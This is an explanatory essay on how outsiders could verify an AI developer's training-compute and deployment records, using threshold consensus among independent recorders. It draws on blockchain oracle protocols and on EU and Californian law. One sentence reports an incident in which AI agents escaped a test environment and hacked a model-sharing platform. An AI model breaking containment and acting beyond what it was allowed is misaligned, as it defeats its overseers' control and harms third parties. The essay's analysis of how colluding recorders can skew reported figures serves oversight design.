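# Verifying an AI developer's compute and deployment records through independent recorders and threshold consensus

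## What developers report and what it means not to trust them

Companies that build large AI models keep records of how much computation they used to train each model and which models they run for which customers. Governments, competitors and the public see little of these records beyond what the company chooses, or is required, to disclose. Verifying them means giving outsiders some reason besides the company's word to accept what it discloses. One family of methods comes from outside AI. Programs on a blockchain sometimes need facts from the outside world, such as a share price, and get them from oracle networks, which are groups of separate reporters whose answers count only when enough of them agree. Web browsers apply a similar rule to website certificates, which must appear in more than one public log. Whether the same approach could work for an AI developer's records is an open and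 mostly untested question.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the company's Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published a comparable internal measurement a month earlier. Kaplan remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data.

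Readers then had to guess which models he meant. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the statement as bad news for any treaty that depends on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied in a comment that "most" leaves room for the biggest models to have used more. He guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 fell below the threshold and that Opus 5.0 possibly did too.

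Financial figures don't settle the question either. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of that quarter's spending. Even if the true figure for a model were three times what the company stated, the difference would be hard to see in the total. This doesn't suggest that Kaplan's number is wrong, but an outsider who doubted it would have no second record to check it against.

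### The records and the cryptography around them

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A total like 10^26 is too large to count one operation at a time, so it must be estimated, and the estimation is complex enough to be studied separately.

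A deployment record lists which model and software ran a service, when, and how much it was used. For example, an entry might show that version 4 of model M answered 2.1 million requests for the coding service between noon and one o'clock. These entries matter because safety test results apply to the particular model tested. If the company later serves a different version under the same name, the results may no longer describe what customers are using.

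Proposals to make records like these trustworthy often use three cryptographic tools. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash works as a fingerprint of the file.

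A commitment uses that fingerprint to fix a piece of data without revealing it. The developer publishes the hash today and keeps the file private. If it later shows the file to a regulator, the regulator hashes it and compares. There is a catch when the data are easy to guess. Suppose the secret is a compute figure to three significant digits, somewhere between 10^20 and 10^29. There are only 8,100 such figures, and a laptop can hash all of them in a moment and see which one matches. So the developer first joins a long random string r to the message m and publishes

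c = H(r ‖ m),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined end to end". To open the commitment it reveals both r and m. Until then an outsider can't work backwards from c, and the developer can't switch to a different m.

The third tool is the digital signature. A signer holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature on a text, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. If a signer signs two contradictory statements, anyone who obtains both signed statements can therefore prove it.

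These measures protect data only after someone has recorded it, so a developer can still sign and commit to a false number.

### What the law makes developers report

The European Union's AI Act attaches legal consequences to training compute. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 52(1) then requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative if the provider doesn't notify it, but because the provider calculates the compute, the Commission must first find out by other means that the model qualifies.

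Article 53 also requires providers to keep technical documentation, with an exception for some openly licensed models. Annex XI lists the contents, which include the computational resources used for training (such as the number of FLOP), the training time, the energy consumption, the release date and the methods of distribution. Providers must give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request but don't have to publish it. The Annex requires a description of the model and how it reaches the market, but not a running log of which models served which users.

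Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for giving it incorrect or incomplete information. These fines make lying more expensive but do less to help the Commission detect it, because examining a finished model reveals its size but not how long the company trained it.

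California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Developers of such models with over $500 million in yearly revenue must, in the words of a California Assembly summary, "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework describing how they handle specified high-risk situations. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, notify the state of critical safety incidents, and send it summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. None of these duties requires developers to state how much compute they used.

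This makes Kaplan's statement more important. If most Claude models of 2026 stayed under 10^26 by the law's way of counting, they are not frontier models under SB 53, and the release reports don't apply to them. (backslashN relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which the law also counts.) Anthropic would still be covered by the law as long as one of its models exceeds the threshold, but whether a particular model counts as a frontier model depends on the company's own calculation. The statement also doesn't settle whether the models exceed the European threshold, since a model well below 10^26 can still be above 10^25.

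New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it requires published safety frameworks and incident reports, the latter within 72 hours. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the laws of California, New York and Illinois under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. As in California, reporting a compute figure for each model is not among the main duties in New York. Both states use compute as a condition for coverage, and covered developers report other things.

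*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify it. Verification is still limited. In November the state published recommendations that would require companies to undergo independent testing and verification through all stages of training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature has yet to act on them.

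### Four ways a record can be false

The simplest is a wrong value. The log gives 8 × 10^25 operations for a run that took 3 × 10^26.

A record can also mislead by omission, even if every entry in it is true. A company might train a model partly on a rented cluster and log only the work done in its own buildings. An omission makes the total of the entries wrong, which is one reason a total is harder to trust than any single entry.

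In a later change, the company records an entry correctly, but someone edits it after an accident or before an inspection. Finally, in a split view, different readers get different versions of the same log. A regulator in Brussels might see one list of deployed models while a regulator in Sacramento sees another, and each list is internally consistent.

Cryptography helps with only some of these problems. A published commitment exposes a later change because the altered file no longer matches the hash. Signatures expose a split view if the two readers compare what they received. Neither method detects a wrong value or an omission, since those occur before anything is hashed.

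Checking a record for omissions also requires a definition of what belongs in it. In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The same incident was reportable under the EU's AI Act, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). A file of Californian incident reports could therefore omit it and still be complete under SB 53. Compute logs will need a similar definition, because nobody can say that a log includes every training run until there is agreement on whether abandoned runs and small experiments count.

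### Checking the developer's log or replacing it

An outsider who doesn't want to rely on the developer can either check the developer's log or replace it. Checking the log means testing its entries against other evidence, such as invoices, power readings or a partial re-run of the training. Replacing it means relying on recorders, where a recorder is any party outside the developer that makes and signs its own record of an event. The developer's log then no longer counts as evidence. Replacement is more ambitious because recorders have to be present for every event, while a checker can work from samples.

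Current proposals from the AI industry and its close observers mostly involve checking what developers report. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor verify the disclosures. The company builds the underlying database. It logs each workload in GPU-hours (one graphics chip working for one hour), along with details such as the chip type, model and kind of work. It then weights the hours by chip type and publishes the percentage of compute that goes to each use. In one of the paper's examples, 64 percent goes to capabilities research and 19 percent to serving customers.

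In the proposal's supplements, Dean and Larsen argue that the baseline method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown of AI development, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6 percent. Even with those measures, auditors would still be checking the company's database.

Anthropic published a snapshot of its own compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and said that it plans to embed evaluators from multiple outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Using several organizations rather than one is a step toward independent recorders, but the evaluators would still be working from Anthropic's systems and data.

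Even a perfect check of the uses a developer has logged would not reveal the uses it left out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper, considers uses of thousands of AI chips over several months and divides them into declared uses, which the developer or state has reported, and undeclared ones. For declared uses, a verifier has to confirm that the models and their outputs were produced as claimed, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. To rule out undeclared uses, it has to confirm that the declarations account for all the computing done at known data centers, and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips.

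Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. A full version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so the others provide redundancy. Baker and colleagues expect the layers that rely on chips and devices to remain open to circumvention until a lot of research is done, while those that rely on people need relatively little preparation.

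These redundant layers are different kinds of evidence, so somebody has to weigh a power reading against a whistleblower's account. Agreement among recorders is somewhat like this redundancy, but a threshold rule is more mechanical because it accepts a value only when at least k of n recorders have signed it, for example five of seven.

No published scheme seems to apply a threshold rule to a frontier developer's compute records. The closest schemes are in decentralized computing, where many owners pool their machines and none of them is in charge. *Ratio1* (2025) describes such a network. In its OracleSync component, recorders (called oracle nodes) gather monitoring data from every machine, including processor use, uptime and location. At the end of each fixed period, they agree on one version of the data using a protocol that tolerates some dishonest participants. They also combine and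 sign the machines' proofs of activity and place them on a blockchain. The result is close to a threshold-agreed compute record, but the readings come from each machine's local monitoring data. If a machine's owner can falsify that data, the recorders will agree on a false reading.

*HadAgent* (2026) comes closer to a deployment record. Its blockchain stores hashes of models with their version identifiers, hashes of the inputs and outputs, and digital signatures. The design assumes that more than half of the network's master nodes are honest. Any participant can check an entry by re-running the task and comparing the results. This check would be a problem for a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, because it requires a copy of the model, which is what the company most wants to keep secret.

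Anyone judging the idea for a frontier developer has to draw comparisons from oracle networks, public logs and research on AI verification, none of which was developed for this use.

### The argument for not needing to trust the developer

Put as strongly as possible, the case for independent recorders runs like this:

1. If few enough recorders are faulty, the threshold rule yields a value that honest recorders support.
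2. Honest recorders see the event itself.
3. Nobody can change the record afterwards.
4. Nothing is missing from the record.
5. In practice, few enough recorders are faulty.

Therefore nobody needs to trust the developer.

In this argument, a faulty recorder may report anything, whether from malice, bribery or error. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, because a rule that works despite arbitrary false reports will also work when a recorder has a simpler fault, such as a broken clock.

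The argument looks valid if one premise is repaired. Someone could keep two logs from the start and never alter either, so an unchangeable record does not rule out a split view. The premise about later changes therefore has to include the condition that every reader gets the same record. With that added, the premises together rule out all four kinds of falsehood, and the dispute is about whether the premises are true.

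The threshold rule's guarantee is a mathematical result that holds only if few enough recorders are faulty. Proving it doesn't show whether any actual group of recorders meets that condition, which depends on who owns the recorders, who pays them and what software they share. Oracle networks and public logs provide long experience with the mathematics and with keeping records unaltered, but much less evidence on whether a recorder can see inside a data center.

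A single failure is enough to invalidate the conclusion. Suppose seven honest recorders each read the compute figure off a dashboard that the developer runs, and the figure is false. The consensus rule works correctly, but all seven sign a false number. Or suppose the recorders have their own instruments in every building the developer has disclosed, and the developer trains its next model in another one. Every entry is then true, but the record as a whole is badly wrong because it omits that training run. Or suppose the instruments cover everything, but five of the seven recorders depend on the same cloud company for their income. The rule requires only five signatures, so that company could have enough influence to get a false entry approved.

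The conclusion also applies only to the record. Baker and colleagues point out that even if someone can robustly verify that a model took fewer than a given number of operations, it takes a separate analysis to show that the limit addresses the danger people were worried about. Verification still requires the developer's cooperation, since recorders must have access to the building. If a developer refuses, Baker and colleagues suggest following nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can presume that a party that won't cooperate is hiding a violation.

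## How a threshold rule turns many signed observations into one accepted value

If few enough recorders are faulty, the threshold rule yields a value that honest recorders support. Oracle networks rely on this rule to supply values to blockchain programs, which automatically pay out money based on them. Chainlink runs the most widely used oracle networks. *Validity Is Not Enough*, a study by Zhai, Zhang and colleagues for the February 2026 NDSS security conference, puts its share at 68 percent of all the value that relied on oracle services in May 2025.

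Chainlink's recorders agree on values through a procedure called Offchain Reporting. *Chainlink Offchain Reporting Protocol 3.0* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2025) specifies its third version. The procedure is best known for reporting prices, but its steps don't depend on what is being reported. Suppose seven recorders (n = 7) used it to report a model's training compute, and the designers wanted it to withstand two faulty recorders (f = 2).

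### From a question to an accepted report

1. One recorder acts as leader and sends the others a query, such as how many operations a certain training run had used by midnight on Sunday.
2. Each recorder makes its observation, signs it and sends it to the leader.
3. The leader waits for 2f + 1 observations, here five. It allows a short grace period for late ones and then sends everybody the whole list with the signatures.
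4. Each recorder checks the signatures and works out the median for itself. It then signs a "prepare" message containing a hash of the result and sends it to all the others.
5. A recorder that has matching prepare messages from a quorum of ⌈(n + f + 1)/2⌉ recorders signs a "commit" message. (The brackets mean "round up", so the quorum here is five.) Once it holds commit messages from a quorum, it treats the result as final.
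6. The recorders turn the result into a report and sign that too. The report is ready when f + 1 of them, here three, have signed it.
7. A recorder sends the report to the contract, a program on the blockchain that holds the recorders' public keys. The contract checks the three signatures and stores the value.

The leader can delay a result but can't dictate one on its own. If it makes no progress, the other recorders move on to a new leader, after two seconds in the example settings from Breidenbach and colleagues. They also replace a well-behaved leader after ten rounds. The two rounds of signing in steps 4 and 5 serve different purposes. The prepare messages stop two different results from going through in the same round. The commit messages matter when the recorders replace a leader halfway, because the new leader then has to continue with any result that some recorder may already treat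 as final.

The contract requires only three signatures, although five recorders had to agree on the result. If at most two recorders are faulty, any three signers include at least one honest one, and an honest recorder signs a report only if it comes from a result that a quorum has made final. Three signatures are therefore enough to show that a quorum agreed. Requiring more would raise the cost, because every signature takes space and computing time on the blockchain, where a single transaction can cost tens or hundreds of dollars.

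### Why the median resists two liars but not three

Say that three honest recorders put the training run at 4.8, 5.0 and 5.1 × 10^25 operations. They differ a little because they measure in different ways. Two liars both report 0.9 × 10^25. In order, the five observations are

0.9, 0.9, **4.8**, 5.0, 5.1

and the median is 4.8. The average would have been 3.34, well below anything an honest recorder saw. If the liars had exaggerated instead and reported 50, the median would have been 5.1. They can choose where in the honest range the result falls, but they can't move it outside.

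If at most f recorders are faulty, the median of 2f + 1 observations cannot be higher than every honest observation. If it were, the median and the f observations above it would all have come from faulty recorders, which would require f + 1 of them. The same argument shows that the median cannot be lower than every honest observation. Zhai and colleagues give the argument for longer lists as well.

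In one Chainlink report on the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, for example, two recorders gave a price of about $27 billion while the others all gave prices between $3,861 and $3,892. Nobody outside the network knows whether a bug or something worse caused the two outliers, but they made little difference to the median.

If three of the five observations come from liars who all report 0.9 × 10^25, the median is 0.9 × 10^25. That is under the EU's line of 10^25, although every honest recorder put the run at about five times as much. All the signatures would still be valid. Even the honest recorders would sign, because at that stage they only check that the median of the list was computed correctly and don't compare it with their own reading. Two liars can shift the accepted value by a few percent, but three can set it to any number.

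A median also needs values that have an order. Much of a deployment record consists of entries such as the hash of a model file, and there is no middle value between two hashes. For those entries, the rule has to count identical answers instead. The second and third versions of Offchain Reporting allow this because they let designers choose another way to combine the observations.

### Why price feeds assume that fewer than a third are faulty

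The limit on liars comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger and must agree on one plan, though some of them may be traitors. With spoken messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal. Even one traitor among three can prevent agreement, because a loyal general who hears conflicting stories can't tell which of the other two is lying. With signed messages that nobody can forge, the loyal generals can agree despite any number of traitors.

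Offchain Reporting signs its messages but still needs more than two-thirds of its recorders to be honest, because it can't count on messages arriving within a known time. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer proved that agreement requires at least 3f + 1 participants, even with signatures, when message delays have a limit but either nobody knows what it is or it starts to hold only at some unknown moment. The internet is roughly like this. When a recorder hasn't answered, the others can't tell whether it has crashed, is refusing to answer, or just has a slow connection.

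Suppose a network has six recorders, two of them faulty. Two of the six may never answer, so four signatures must be enough to accept a value. The honest recorders are A, B, C and D, and messages between the first two and the last two are delayed. One of the faulty recorders is the leader. It sends A and B a list with a median of 4.8, and C and D a different list with a median of 5.1. Both faulty recorders then sign both results. Each pair sees four matching signatures and accepts, so the network now has two official values. The contradictory signatures will prove who cheated once the delayed messages arrive, but by then a contract may have acted on one of the values.

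A seventh recorder prevents this. Quorums of five out of seven share at least three recorders (5 + 5 − 7 = 3), and at least one of those three is honest. An honest recorder signs only one result per round, so two different results can't both reach five. In general, a quorum of q recorders has to meet two conditions:

q ≤ n − f, so that the honest recorders can proceed when the faulty ones are silent;

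2q − n ≥ f + 1, so that any two quorums share an honest recorder.

Putting the largest allowed q into the second condition gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1. The protocol uses the smallest q that meets the second condition, ⌈(n + f + 1)/2⌉, as its quorum.

Breidenbach and colleagues also consider honest recorders that crash. If two of the seven are lying and a third loses power, the network may stop producing reports, but it must not produce a false one. Reporting resumes when the third comes back. They also admit that their model doesn't cover a software error that takes down every recorder at once, which is one way that recorders that seem independent can fail together.

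### Forging and blocking

Under a plain k-of-n threshold rule, which is simpler than Offchain Reporting, each honest recorder signs only a value it believes. Getting a false value accepted takes k colluding recorders, so the forging number is k. To block every value, enough recorders must refuse to sign that fewer than k remain. If b refuse, this means n − b < k. The smallest such b, the blocking number, is n − k + 1, so the forging and blocking numbers always add up to n + 1.

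For seven recorders the choices are these:

| Signatures required (k) | Forging number | Blocking number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

Requiring more signatures makes forgery harder but obstruction easier, and the only way to make both harder is to add recorders. The right threshold depends on which failure is worse. A gap in a compute record is visible, while a false entry looks just like a true one, which favors a high k. But a developer with something to hide might be satisfied with a gap, and under a five-of-seven rule three silent recorders are enough to create one. A high k therefore makes sense only if a missing entry has consequences, such as an inspection. If the rule simply punished the developer for gaps, a competitor could gain by bribing recorders to stay silent.

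Offchain Reporting provides weaker protection than the thresholds in the table. Its contract requires only f + 1 signatures, so with seven recorders, three colluders can sign a false report and send it straight to the contract. Three can also block a report, because the remaining four fall short of the quorum of five. The number needed to forge a report and the number needed to block one therefore add up to six instead of eight. Price feeds use the lower signature requirement to save on fees, but a compute record has little reason to, because checking five signatures for one entry a week costs almost nothing.

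Requiring more signatures wouldn't be enough, because honest recorders will sign a bad median as long as it follows from the list, as the example with three liars showed. They would also have to refuse to sign any result more than, say, 10 percent from their own observation. Three liars could then still prevent an entry, but they couldn't get honest recorders to sign 0.9 × 10^25. However, honest recorders whose instruments disagree by more than 10 percent might block each other.

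This assumes that the list of recorders is fixed. mmapped.blog's *The off-chain reporting protocol* (2024), a short guide to the system, notes that the contract's owner can add and remove recorders. Anyone who can do that alone can appoint colluders until they have enough signatures, so forging a value effectively takes only one party. If the record is to work without trust in the developer, control of the list matters as much as k, and the developer can't have that control.

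### What a deadline of days would change

A compute record can wait longer than a price feed, which is of little use a day late. The EU gives developers two weeks to report that a model has crossed its compute threshold. Suppose the rule gave recorders seven days to submit an observation and counted anyone who missed the deadline as faulty. If honest recorders can always deliver within a week, the main reason for the one-third limit on faulty recorders disappears, because a missing observation can no longer come from an honest recorder that is merely slow.

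Take the three liars again. They won because the leader closed the list at five observations and so left out two of the four honest recorders. With a deadline everyone gets in, and the list might be

0.9, 0.9, 0.9, **4.8**, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2

The median is 4.8. If honest observations outnumber false ones, the median stays within the range of the honest observations, so seven recorders can now tolerate three liars instead of two. In general, n = 2f + 1 recorders are enough to tolerate f liars, which means any minority can be dishonest. *DORA* (Chakka, Joshi et al., 2023) proves the same result for a related step, in which one recorder collects values from several data sources. If the sources must answer within a fixed time, 2f + 1 of them are enough. Without a time limit, the recorder should contact 3f + 1 sources and wait for 2f + 1 to reply.

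The recorders would still have to agree on which observations arrived in time, because a liar could send a signed observation to only half of them a second before the deadline. They can settle this with the signed-message solution to the generals' problem, forwarding what they received over several more rounds, which fit easily into another day. If a leader sends out two different lists, this forwarding also exposes it before any recorder has accepted either list.

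Honest recorders could miss the deadline. If two of the four do, the list has three false values and two honest ones, and the result is 0.9 again. This is a risk in a data center, where the developer controls the building's power and network connection. A week is long enough for someone to carry a recorder's readings out on a disk, so it is fairly reasonable to assume that honest recorders will meet the deadline. But somebody has to plan for this, and a cautious designer might keep 3f + 1 recorders anyway.

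Chakka and colleagues also require only a simple majority of recorders to be honest, but they design their protocol for recorders that can't count on a deadline. Because honest recorders usually report nearly the same price, the protocol sets an "agreement distance" d in advance and looks for f + 1 observations that all lie within d of one another. At least one of these must be honest, so any false ones are at most d away from an honest value. The protocol accepts the average of the first such group to appear on the blockchain. If no group forms in time, it falls back on a larger network of 3f + 1 recorders and takes the usual median.

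They simulated this with 30 days of Bitcoin prices from seven exchanges, a period that included the collapse of the exchange FTX. The average price was about $19,605. A group formed in 93 percent of rounds when d was $25, and in 99 percent when d was $53.

The result can now fall outside the honest range by up to d, which could be enough to matter near a legal threshold. Suppose there are five recorders, d is 0.1 × 10^25, and the three honest readings are 1.02, 1.03 and 1.05 × 10^25. Two dishonest recorders both report 0.93 × 10^25. Their reports and the honest 1.02 form a valid group, whose average is 0.96 × 10^25. This puts the model below the EU's line of 10^25, although every honest reading was above it. For compute records, a deadline looks like the better way to get to a simple majority.

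### How far liars can move a result inside the honest range

The wider the range of honest observations, the weaker the median's guarantee. Earlier work on prices had mostly treated this range as negligible. Zhai and colleagues checked this using 84,097 reports on the price of ether in dollars that Chainlink's network had published on Ethereum between March 2021 and June 2025. The network has 31 recorders and tolerates ten faulty ones. The researchers dropped the reports that lacked some recorders' observations, about 13 percent of the total, and another 66 that seemed to contain wild values. They treated the remaining 72,711 as honest.

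In the worst case, during a violent market swing, the honest observations ranged from $3,076.76 to $3,510.31, a spread of 13.13 percent. Dishonest observers could in principle have moved the result from $3,302.30 to either end of that range.

The researchers then simulated what ten colluding recorders could have done to each report. If all ten send extremely high or low values, the median shifts by about seven places on average in a list of 31. If one of the ten is also the leader, it can include only the 21 highest observations, the minimum number the protocol requires, and omit the rest as if they had never arrived. This shifts the median by nearly 15 places, almost to the end of the list.

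In the worst report, the expected error was 3.57 percent with an honest leader and 8.47 percent with a faulty one. In nine reports out of ten, it stayed below 0.2 percent with an honest leader and below 0.5 percent with a faulty one. Chainlink normally publishes a new report when the price moves by 0.5 percent, so in most cases the liars would have gained very little. Still, a single distorted price in the worst report could have shifted hundreds of thousands of dollars in forced sales on the lending service Aave.

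The study describes an earlier version of the protocol, in which the contract received the whole list and took the median itself. In version 3.0, the recorders take the median before they sign. But the leader still puts the list together and the others still accept any list with 2f + 1 valid observations, so the same trick should work.

Even a small shift would matter for a compute record, because the law sets a sharp threshold. Suppose five honest recorders read 0.98, 1.01, 1.02, 1.04 and 1.05 × 10^25, and two dishonest ones report 0.5 × 10^25. The median of all seven observations is 1.01 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold. If a faulty leader keeps only the five lowest, the median falls to 0.98 × 10^25. The guarantee still holds, since an honest recorder did report that value, but the model is no longer presumed risky. The conditional at the start of the argument is therefore true in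 a rather weak sense, because honest recorders "support" the accepted value only in that it lies within the range of their readings. How much assurance this gives depends on how closely independent measurements of compute agree.

Zhai and colleagues suggest dropping the grace period, which would limit what a faulty leader can choose from, and having more recorders per liar. In their simulations without the grace period, the largest upward error fell from 7.85 percent in the present configuration to 2.83 percent with n = 5f + 1 and 1.96 percent with n = 6f + 1. They also propose replacing the median with a function that discards the f highest and f lowest values, then averages every f-th remaining value. With n = 5f + 1, this limits the gap between the highest and lowest results that liars could produce to a third of the honest range. With a median, the gap can approach the whole range.

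A legal threshold may allow an easier fix. Each recorder could report whether the run exceeded 10^25 operations, and the model would count as above the threshold once f + 1 recorders had said yes, since at least one of them would have to be honest. In the example, four honest recorders say yes and only three are needed, so the two liars cannot prevent that result, provided every answer is counted. This rule would tend to treat borderline models as covered, and developers would probably object.

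### One joint signature or a list of separate ones

The contract in Offchain Reporting checks a list of ordinary signatures. A threshold signature instead combines the approval of several recorders into a single signature. In an older post, *Threshold Signatures in Chainlink*, Chainlink explained how any t of n recorders can produce such a signature, while fewer than t can't.

The signing key is the value of a polynomial at zero, and each recorder holds one other point on the curve. When t = 2, the curve is a straight line, so two recorders' points determine it, but one point doesn't reveal where it crosses the vertical axis. Larger values of t need curves of higher degree. Nobody should know the whole key, so each recorder generates a random curve and gives every recorder a point on it, and the group uses the sum of the curves. To approve a report, t recorders each sign with their share,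 and their partial signatures combine into a complete one that anybody can check against the group's single public key.

A threshold signature saves money when there are many signers. By the post's estimate, checking 2,000 separate confirmations might have cost over $3,000 on Ethereum on an expensive day, compared with about $2 for a threshold signature. It gives no extra protection against collusion, since t colluders can forge with either method.

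A threshold signature also brings two complications. First, the signers must all sign exactly the same value. In *Instant Resonance*, Xian, Zeng and colleagues (2024) studied oracle networks where this often fails because the recorders look up a changing figure at slightly different moments. Recorders of training compute would have the same trouble because their measurements differ, so they would need to settle on a median before anyone signs. Second, a signature under the group's key doesn't reveal which recorders took part, and investigators would want to know that if a false entry came to light a year later. A list of seven ordinary signatures would show who signed and take up less than half a kilobyte, so it seems clearly better for a weekly record.

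### Accepting a claim unless someone disputes it

Some oracles require agreement only when someone disputes a claim. Someone posts a claim with a deposit, and the claim stands if nobody challenges it within a set time. A challenger must also post a deposit. The dispute then goes to a slower procedure, often a vote, and the losing side forfeits its deposit. Since most claims go unchallenged, this method costs very little to run.

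If a claim stands unless one of n watchers challenges it, a false claim gets through only when all n stay quiet, and any one of them can hold up any claim. The forging number is n and the blocking number is one, the same as for a rule that requires every recorder's signature. But an absent watcher makes acceptance more likely, whereas an absent recorder under a threshold rule makes it less likely. A watcher who is present but can't tell whether the claim is true also makes acceptance more likely. The EU's notification duty already works a bit like this challenge rule, since the developer's own figure stands unless the Commission challenges it.

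A dispute-based oracle also needs a way to settle disputes. In *On Public Crowdsource-based Mechanisms for a Decentralized Blockchain Oracle*, Nelaturu, Adler and colleagues designed a vote on true-or-false questions that anyone can join by staking money. Ordinary voters get a random question and may stake only a small amount, so an attacker can't easily concentrate on one question. Certifiers choose their question but must stake a large deposit. Votes are weighted by the money staked on them. When the two groups agree on an answer, those who voted for it earn a reward and those who voted against it lose their stake. When the groups disagree, the certifiers lose their whole deposit.

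Each participant first publishes a commitment to its vote and opens it later, so the votes stay secret until the end. Recorders of compute could do the same, which would stop a lazy recorder from waiting to copy the others' reports, though not from copying the developer's figure.

Nelaturu and colleagues show that under certain conditions, including an honest majority, voting honestly is the best strategy if the others do too. They define the correct answer as the one most participants privately believe. That may work for election or football results, which anyone can look up. But very few members of the public could look up how many operations a company used in a training run, and most could rely only on what the company had said.

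## Whether recorders see the event or only the developer's account of it

Professional recorders can be in the same position as those voters. The argument's second premise is that honest recorders see the event itself, and no rule for counting signatures can make that true. People who build oracle networks call this the oracle problem. A blockchain program has no direct access to outside events, so it has to rely on whoever reports them.

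Caldarelli (2025) argues in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* that the oracle problem is about knowledge and not just technology. A blockchain can keep data intact once they arrive, but it can't guarantee that they were true. Oraclize, an early service, gave cryptographic proof that it had passed on a source's data unaltered, but users still depended on a single service, and the source could be wrong. Orisi, a Bitcoin project, used several reporters so that no one reporter could manipulate the data. But they could collude, and because they were anonymous, one person could pose as several.

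Even when every reporter is honest, their agreement is evidence about an event only if they had separate ways of finding out about it.

### A hundred honest copies

Suppose a developer puts a usage file on its server every midnight, and a hundred honest recorders download it and sign it. According to one night's file, version 4 of model M answered 50 million requests that day, but version 5, which nobody outside the company has tested, actually answered 15 million of them. The file also omits 5 million requests from a government customer. The recorders compare hashes, find that they match, and publish the hash with a hundred valid signatures.

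This does prevent some kinds of cheating. If the developer edits the file in March, before an inspection, the new version won't match the hash. It's also hard for the developer to show different files to different recorders. A group of 100 recorders with a quorum of 67 can tolerate 33 faulty ones. If the developer sends one file to half the group and a different file to the rest, neither file gets enough signatures. Regulators in Brussels and Sacramento can also check their copies against the same public hash.

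If a developer's file contains a wrong value and an omission, both remain after a hundred recorders download and sign it, and adding more recorders would not help. The recorders are not lying, since each did download the file, but a reader would be wrong to treat their signatures as independent confirmations of what happened.

Say a regulator starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the file is false. Recorders who copy it will sign it whether it is true or false, so after a hundred signatures the chance is still 10 percent. Now take three recorders with their own instruments. Each confirms a true file 90 percent of the time and a false one 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. If all three confirm the file, the chance that it is false becomes

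(0.1 × 0.1³) / (0.1 × 0.1³ + 0.9 × 0.9³) ≈ 0.00015,

or about 1 in 6,600. Three mediocre instruments are worth more than any number of copies.

Copying can also do harm when only some recorders do it. Suppose two of seven recorders measure a training run at 3 × 10^26 operations, while the other five copy the developer's figure of 8 × 10^25. The median is 8 × 10^25, and the two recorders who observed the run look like outliers. Caldarelli makes a similar point about price feeds that smooth out extreme values, noting that an outlier isn't necessarily wrong.

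The median is false even though all seven recorders are honest and it lies within the range of their observations, as the threshold rule guarantees. The forging number here is effectively zero, because the developer can get a false value accepted without any recorder's help. A designer should therefore count every recorder that copies from the developer as controlled by the developer.

### Proving which server a figure came from

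Part of the oracle problem has a technical solution. When a browser opens a secure web page, it checks the server's identity and agrees with the server on secret keys for the session, which both use to authenticate everything they send. The browser can verify that the page came from the server, but it can't prove this to anyone else, because it holds the same keys and could have made up the page itself. Similarly, a recorder who downloads a usage file can't prove that it came from the developer unless the developer signs it.

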